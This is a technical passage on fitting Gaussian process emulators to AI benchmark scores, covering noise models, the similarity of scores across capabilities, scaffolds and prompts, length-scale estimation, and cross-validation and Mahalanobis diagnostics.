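| Nugget | Typical source | Repeat the middle configuration | Test an outer configuration |
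|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | ACE capability, 109 problems | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.31 | Scientific agent, average of five runs | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1.54 | Scientific agent, one run | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The agent's nuggets come from pooling the three problems in Wiedmann and colleagues' work on which the specialist model beats the agent's own model. Repeating a configuration is better than testing a new one when the nugget exceeds about 0.95. A tester using ACE will therefore almost always do better to test another capability, while someone running an agent once per configuration will often do better to repeat the middle configuration.

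Binois, Huang and colleagues add that a rule that looks only one run ahead undervalues new configurations in one respect, because it ignores that the tester can repeat them later. Their method looks several runs ahead, and looking further ahead tends to produce more repeats overall.

Repeating an evaluation helps only if the noise differs between runs. If the model gives the same answers every time, rerunning the same questions adds no information, and the tester needs new questions for that configuration.

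### Normal or binomial noise

A score based on m pass-or-fail tasks has a binomial distribution, not a normal one. A binomial emulator applies the Gaussian process to a hidden quantity, such as the log-odds of passing, and converts it to a probability, so it can't predict an impossible score such as 850%. The binomial distribution also makes the noise depend on the pass rate automatically.

Huang and colleagues considered a binomial model for ProEval but chose normal noise because it gives exact formulas for the benchmark average and its uncertainty. The binomial model needs approximations, which they were concerned could introduce errors.

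Huang and colleagues did try a Gaussian process classifier, a binomial emulator for single pass-or-fail results. With 1% of the questions, its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash on StrategyQA was 16.5 points, worse than random sampling and worse than emulators that assume normal noise, whether they used raw or tuned prompt features. On SVAMP, its error was 5.2 points, better than random sampling and the emulator with raw features but worse than the one with tuned features. They say the classifier needs more investigation, and two benchmarks are too few to reject binomial models.

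The choice between a normal and a binomial likelihood matters little for a typical ACE score. At a pass rate of 75%, about 27 of the 109 problems are failures, which is enough for the normal approximation to be good. The choice matters more for single agent runs. In Zhang and colleagues' trade-data benchmark, GPT-4o solved one task perfectly in 14 of 30 runs and scored zero in the other 16, depending on whether it ever tried a different page number after an error. The choice matters most when failures are rare. With no failures in 100 tests, a normal model with an estimated noise of zero would rule out every failure rate except zero. The binomial likelihood of a failure rate q is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which falls to half its maximum at q = 0.7% and to about 5% of its maximum at q = 3%.

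A binomial emulator is also unlikely to have a near-singular matrix. One standard way to fit it, the Laplace approximation, inverts

I + W^½ K W^½

where K is the covariance matrix of the log-odds and W is a diagonal matrix with the entries mp(1 − p). Every eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 1. No entry of W exceeds m/4, so with n configurations and a log-odds variance of 1, the condition number is at most 1 + nm/4. For ACE this is about 2,100, almost the same as with the normal model's nugget. A perfect score has a small entry in W and therefore little weight, whereas a normal model with an estimated noise of zero would treat it as exact.

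## Whether similar configurations get similar scores

Neighbouring configurations can get different scores because of noise or because their true scores differ. Extra tasks or reruns can't remove a difference in true scores. An emulator is useful only if configurations that are close in its input space have similar true scores. The evidence that they do varies with whether a configuration's position in that space comes from text, a category such as the scaffold, or a numeric setting such as a time limit.

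### Capabilities placed by their descriptions

Afkanpour and colleagues assume that a model's score varies smoothly across their map of mathematical capabilities. In support, they cite three studies from 2024 on correlated performance in related capabilities, and show that descriptions of capabilities in the same area have similar embeddings. But similar embeddings are evidence that the descriptions are similar, not that the scores are. Correlated performance may only mean that models that do well on one capability tend to do well on another, in which case a single model's scores on the two could still be far apart.

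In a rough check using 48 of o3-mini's published scores from six areas, the area a score comes from explains about 23% of the variance. That share falls to about 7% without the area that includes the four perfect scores in logic and proof. In algebra alone, scores run from 50% on exponential and logarithmic equations to 97% on abstract algebra.

The near-repeats in ACE's list are a stricter test because any text-based measure should place them close together. The table gives their scores in percent.

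| Capability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-delta limits | 41 | 58 | 36 | 58 | 18 |
| Epsilon-delta proofs | 85 | 86 | 86 | 67 | 48 |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 89 | 68 | 64 | 33 | 43 |
| Eigenvalue methods | 86 | 95 | 83 | 31 | 83 |

For o3-mini, the gaps are 28 and 27 points, about five times their standard errors. Two capabilities picked at random would differ by about 23 points on average. Merging the two epsilon-delta capabilities would be a mistake, despite their similar names. One possible cause of the gaps is that o4-mini wrote separate instructions and scoring code for each capability, so the code may score two similar topics more or less strictly.

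Several models share much of the gap, so the tester can shrink it by subtracting the other four models' average score from o3-mini's. On epsilon-delta limits o3-mini is 20 points above that average, and on proofs it is 15 points above, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 5. The gap for the eigenvalue pair shrinks from 27 points to 14, and the standard deviation of o3-mini's ten algebra scores falls from 19 points to 12. An emulator that predicts the difference between a model's score and other models' average has a smoother function to learn, which may partly explain why ProEval's score features did better than its text features.

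### Why distances on a t-SNE map are doubtful

ACE's emulator measures distances on its t-SNE map, and t-SNE changes the original embedding distances in ways that matter to a Gaussian process.

For each capability i, t-SNE converts the embedding distance d to every other capability into a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2hᵢ²). It sets the width hᵢ separately for each capability so that all have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A tight group of near-repeats and a loose group of related topics can therefore have similar spacing on the map. A Gaussian process with one length-scale would then assign similar correlations to the scores within each group.

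The method then arranges the points so that the weights on the map match the original ones. It imposes a large penalty for placing true neighbours far apart but a small one for placing unrelated points fairly close together. Distances between clusters therefore carry little information, yet the emulator uses them to set how much a result in algebra affects a prediction in geometry.

In many implementations, the map also depends on a random starting arrangement, and standard t-SNE has no formula for adding a point to an existing map. Afkanpour and colleagues plan to let ACE create new capabilities during an evaluation. Each new capability would require a new map, which could change the correlations between capabilities already tested.

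PCA avoids most of these problems because it is a fixed linear projection, but two components may discard differences that affect the scores. A tester could instead apply a correlation function to the distances between the full embeddings. With a single length-scale, this adds no parameters. Using the full embeddings would remove the distortion caused by the map, but not the gap between the two epsilon-delta capabilities.

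### Scaffolds and prompts

Scaffolds have no natural order. Zhang and colleagues compared the four that come with τ-bench, using the same 15 customer-service tasks for each model.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

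The largest change, 0.267, is GPT-4o's drop from tool-calling to ReAct. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under one scaffold and comes last under another. The evidence is weak, though, because six tasks changed in one direction between these two scaffolds and two in the other, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

Their own trade-data benchmark gives clearer evidence. On a task with duplicate records, all seven models scored 1.000 with the original scaffold, which handled most of the task itself. With a scaffold that left the task to the models, four still scored 1.000, GPT-4o fell to 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. Because the effect of changing the scaffold varied so much by model, a correlation between scaffolds estimated from one group of models could be badly wrong for the next model.

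An emulator should not number the scaffolds from 1 to 4, because that would place act between few-shot and ReAct for no reason. A simple alternative gives every pair of different scaffolds the same correlation c. For k scaffolds, the condition number of their correlation matrix is then

[1 + (k − 1)c] / (1 − c)

With four scaffolds and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the condition number is only 37. If the emulator multiplies the scaffold correlation by a correlation for the numeric settings, and the tester runs every combination, the two condition numbers also multiply. Scaffolds therefore add little to the numerical problem unless they are nearly interchangeable. A more flexible model estimates a separate correlation for each of the six pairs of scaffolds, which takes far more data than one small table provides.

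The effect of a prompt change on scores ranges from trivial to decisive. Wiedmann and colleagues varied two parts of the prompt in their scientific tasks: an instruction to verify the answer and information about the task. The instruction had four versions, ranging from no mention of checking to an order not to submit without convincing evidence. The information ranged from nothing extra to a full recipe. They measured each part's effect as the range of average scores across its versions, divided by the standard deviation between reruns.

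| Problem | Verification instruction | Task information | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA promoter regions | 0.13 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| Redshift of galaxies | 0.13 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| RNA folding | 0.08 | 1.50 | 0.26 |

The information had 11 to 19 times the effect of the verification instruction, although both are text in the prompt. An embedding might not show which addition mattered more. The small effect of the verification instruction supports treating those four versions as near neighbours, at least on average. The experiment didn't compare paraphrases of the same instruction, so it doesn't show that every small rewording is harmless.

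### Numeric settings and interactions

The case for smoothness is strongest for numeric settings. On the AgentCE-Bench grid, the stronger models' scores fall as either setting increases, so a tested cell's score helps predict the scores of neighbouring cells. But each setting needs its own length-scale, and the right length-scale may depend on the other settings.

Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes. More time raised the share of runs that finished, both with the largest Qwen model and with the two smaller ones. It raised the average score of the finished runs with the largest model but lowered it with the smaller two. The researchers suggest that weaker agents spend the extra time on an unproductive approach and eventually submit a poor answer.

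An additive correlation function cannot represent this reversal, because it assumes that extra time has the same effect on every model. A product of correlations can, because a result at 20 minutes then has little effect on predictions for agents that use a very different model. However, each test then informs fewer predictions. The importance of settings also varies between model families. Task information mattered more than the time limit for the Qwen agents, but the time limit mattered more for Claude Sonnet 5. Length-scales fitted to one family would therefore be poorly suited to the other.

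### What estimation does when neighbours disagree

Maximum likelihood can fit a large gap between neighbours' scores by shortening the length-scale or by raising the nugget, with different consequences. Suppose a tester knows that o3-mini scored 58% on epsilon-delta limits and wants to predict its score on epsilon-delta proofs, which was 86%. The table assumes a mean of 75% and the same total variance in every row.

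| Emulator | Correlation | Nugget | Prediction | Standard deviation of a new score | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long length-scale, sampling noise only | 0.95 | 0.035 | 59% | 8 points | 3.3 |
| Short length-scale | 0.10 | 0.035 | 73% | 20 points | 0.6 |
| Long length-scale, large nugget | 0.95 | 1 | 67% | 18 points | 1.1 |

The first emulator's prediction is wrong, and its stated uncertainty is too low. With a short length-scale, the prediction is close to the average, and testing one capability gives little information about any other. The stated uncertainty is then accurate, but the tester could have predicted the average without an emulator.

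With a large nugget, the emulator can still learn the general level of a cluster. Given results for eight such neighbours instead of one, it would estimate the smooth part of the target's score with a standard deviation of about 6 points. With the short length-scale, the standard deviation would still be about 20 points. A nugget is therefore the better explanation when related capabilities share a general level but also vary individually.

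The tester can check whether such a nugget represents more than noise by comparing it with the sampling error. In this example, a nugget of 1 implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, but sampling noise with 109 problems per capability is only about 4 points. The rest must be real variation between neighbouring capabilities. The interval for an untested capability's true score should include this variation but not the sampling noise. An emulator that knew only each capability's area would need an even larger nugget, about 3.3 if the area explains 23% of the variance. With a nugget that large, no cluster could make the matrix hard to invert, but the predictions would be only slightly better than predicting the average score.

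### When every configuration gets the same score

The opposite failure occurs when the scores are all identical. Suppose a model solves every puzzle in 15 tested cells of the AgentCE-Bench grid. The tester has fixed the mean at 50% and the process standard deviation at 25 points, and assumes no noise because every pass rate is 100%. By Karvonen and Oates's theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, the most likely length-scale is then infinite. The same happens if the model fails every puzzle.

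As the length-scale grows, every correlation approaches 1, so the correlation matrix R approaches a matrix of ones, which has one eigenvalue of 15 and 14 of zero. If all the scores differ from the mean by the same amount, those differences lie along the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue, and the misfit stays bounded. Meanwhile log|R| falls without limit, so the likelihood keeps improving.

The condition number can be large even when no two configurations are close together. Under the Gaussian function, two configurations at opposite ends of an axis give a condition number of 4 million if the length-scale is 1,000 times the axis length. In that case, removing near-duplicates or spreading out the tests would not help.

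The stated uncertainty also shrinks, and in the limit the emulator predicts 100% everywhere with a standard deviation of zero. Even if all 15 cells were at the easy end of the grid, it would predict with certainty that the model can handle 21 hidden slots and 25 decoys. With the length-scale fixed at 0.3, the prediction for a cell that far away would be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

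Several obvious changes don't solve the problem. Karvonen and Oates prove that the length-scale is still infinite if the software also estimates the process variance, or if it chooses the length-scale by leaving out one score at a time. If the software estimates both the mean and the process variance, the estimated mean is 100%, so every deviation from it is zero and the estimated variance is too. The reported uncertainty is therefore zero at any length-scale, even if the matrix is well conditioned. A nugget set as a fixed multiple of the process variance doesn't help, because it is also zero.

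Nearly constant scores are also a problem. Karvonen and Oates show that two data sets can be arbitrarily close to each other and to a constant, yet lead to predictive distributions that barely overlap.

Assuming a fixed, positive noise variance prevents the collapse. With n tests, a nugget δ and an infinite length-scale, the prediction and its variance are

ŷ = μ + [n / (n + δ)] · (average score − μ)

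s² = σ² · δ / (n + δ)

If the tester adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each cell before calculating the noise, the nugget is 0.29 and the prediction becomes 99%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This is reasonable for cells like the tested ones, but the emulator gives the same figures for the hardest cell on the grid. The nugget makes the matrix invertible, but an infinite length-scale is still the best fit because no other correlations give a lower misfit or a lower determinant.

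The tester therefore needs another source of information about the length-scale. Karvonen and Oates prove that a suitable prior, which makes very long length-scales improbable, keeps the estimate finite, but they consider the choice of prior too arbitrary for general-purpose software. For an established benchmark, the tester can avoid an arbitrary choice by using weaker models' scores, which show how quickly performance can fall across the same grid, though harder tests would be better still.

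Scores can also stay constant as just one setting varies. Karvonen and Oates prove that, on a complete grid with a product correlation function, the fitted length-scale for that setting is then infinite. If agents with full instructions scored the same at every time limit, an emulator fitted only to their scores would predict that time has no effect. That length-scale would be wrong for agents with no extra information, whose scores on Wiedmann and colleagues' redshift problem fell when they had more time.

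### Leaving out whole clusters

The usual check on an emulator is to leave out one score, predict it from the others, and repeat this for every score. The calculation is cheap. If Q is the inverse of the covariance matrix, including noise, and the mean is known, then

error at point i = [Q(y − μ**1**)]ᵢ / Qᵢᵢ

variance of that error = 1 / Qᵢᵢ

Leave-one-out error can be misleading when configurations are clustered, because it measures only how well the emulator predicts near-duplicates of configurations already tested. Suppose eight capabilities have a correlation of 0.95 with one another and 0 with all others, the process standard deviation is 20 points, and the nugget is 0.035. If the emulator is correct, its typical error is about 6 points for one left-out score from this cluster and about 20 points for a capability in a new cluster.

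Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, extend the shortcut to groups. If f is the set of points left out together,

errors for the group = (Q_ff)⁻¹ [Q(y − μ**1**)]_f

covariance of those errors = (Q_ff)⁻¹

where Q_ff contains only the group's rows and columns. They tried this on a problem of locating a source of contamination. Leaving out clusters of observations together gave a better assessment of the emulator, and better parameter estimates, than leaving out single observations. The formula keeps the length-scale from the full data, so a stricter test would estimate it again without each group.

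The groups left out should match the emulator's intended use. For ACE, leaving out one area at a time tests whether the emulator can predict a new area, while leaving out single capabilities is fairer if the tester only wants to fill gaps within known areas. In Afkanpour and colleagues' test, almost every held-out capability probably had related capabilities in the other half, so the errors are weak evidence of how well the emulator predicts new areas. A tester comparing scaffolds should leave out a whole scaffold. If the configurations share tasks, the tester should also leave out some tasks, because the emulator could otherwise seem accurate by reproducing the effect of an unusually easy sample on all the scores.

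### Coverage and the Mahalanobis distance

An emulator with small prediction errors can still be unreliable if its intervals are wrong. Coverage, the share of held-out scores that fall inside their predicted intervals, shows whether the intervals are generally too narrow or too wide. The intervals must account for noise in the held-out evaluation scores, or a good emulator will appear overconfident.

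Coverage ignores the relationship between errors, however. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, fitted an emulator to 20 runs of a function with two inputs and checked it on 25 new runs. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 outputs, which is unremarkable. The sum of squared standardised errors was 24.4, almost exactly the expected 25. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance,

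D = (y* − ŷ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y* − ŷ)

where y* lists the new outputs, ŷ the predictions, and V is the predictive covariance matrix. This also has an expected value of 25, with a standard deviation of 12.4, but the result was 70.4.

For example, suppose an emulator predicts the scores of two neighbouring held-out configurations, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and gives their errors a correlation of 0.95. If the errors turn out to be +10 and −10, each is unremarkable alone because it is only one standard deviation, but the correlation means they were very likely to be in the same direction. The Mahalanobis distance is 40, compared with an expected value of 2. The distance is therefore good at detecting an emulator that assumes too much similarity between neighbours.

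It can also give a false alarm when scores are noisy. If each held-out score has a noise standard deviation of 4.8 points, as an ACE score near 50% does, adding this noise to V reduces the distance from 40 to about 7. Without the noise term, V can be nearly singular when the held-out configurations are close together, so the test would have the same weakness as the emulator.

Bastos and O'Hagan find the source of a large distance by breaking it into uncorrelated errors with a pivoted Cholesky decomposition. The decomposition starts with the point whose prediction is most uncertain, then repeatedly picks the point that remains most uncertain given those already chosen. Large errors early in the sequence suggest a poor variance estimate or a function that varies more in some regions than others. Large errors late suggest that the length-scale is too long or the correlation function is wrong,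 because those points should have been easy to predict from the earlier ones.

In their example, the large errors came at the end. They refitted the emulator with the 25 checking runs and five more, and the estimated length-scale for the first input fell by 27%. On new runs, the Mahalanobis distance was still higher than expected but much less extreme.

How extreme a result must be to indicate a failure is a matter of judgement. According to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a validation guide for users of Gaussian process emulators, a result in the upper or lower 5% of the expected distribution commonly suggests a failure, and one in the upper or lower 0.1% is clear evidence of a failure.

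### Changing the nugget and shuffling the scores

Refitting the emulator with different nuggets tests whether small differences between neighbours control its predictions. A tester could compare the software's default jitter, the value calculated from sampling noise, the maximum likelihood estimate, and a value several times larger. For the two prompts that scored 0.70 and 0.72, the prediction is 850% with the default jitter, 71% with the value calculated from sampling noise, and nearly the same with the other two. This drop shows that the emulator was extrapolating a false slope. Even if the predictions barely change, the choice of nugget may still affect the intervals.

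The tester should do this both with the length-scale fixed and with it re-estimated each time. If the predictions change only when it is re-estimated, the nugget is affecting them through the length-scale, and the likelihood may have two peaks.

These refits all use the same distances, so they can't show whether the configurations' positions are meaningless. A simple test is to shuffle the scores among the configurations, fit the emulator again, and repeat this many times. If the emulator predicts the real scores no better than the shuffled ones, it has found no useful relationship between distance and performance.
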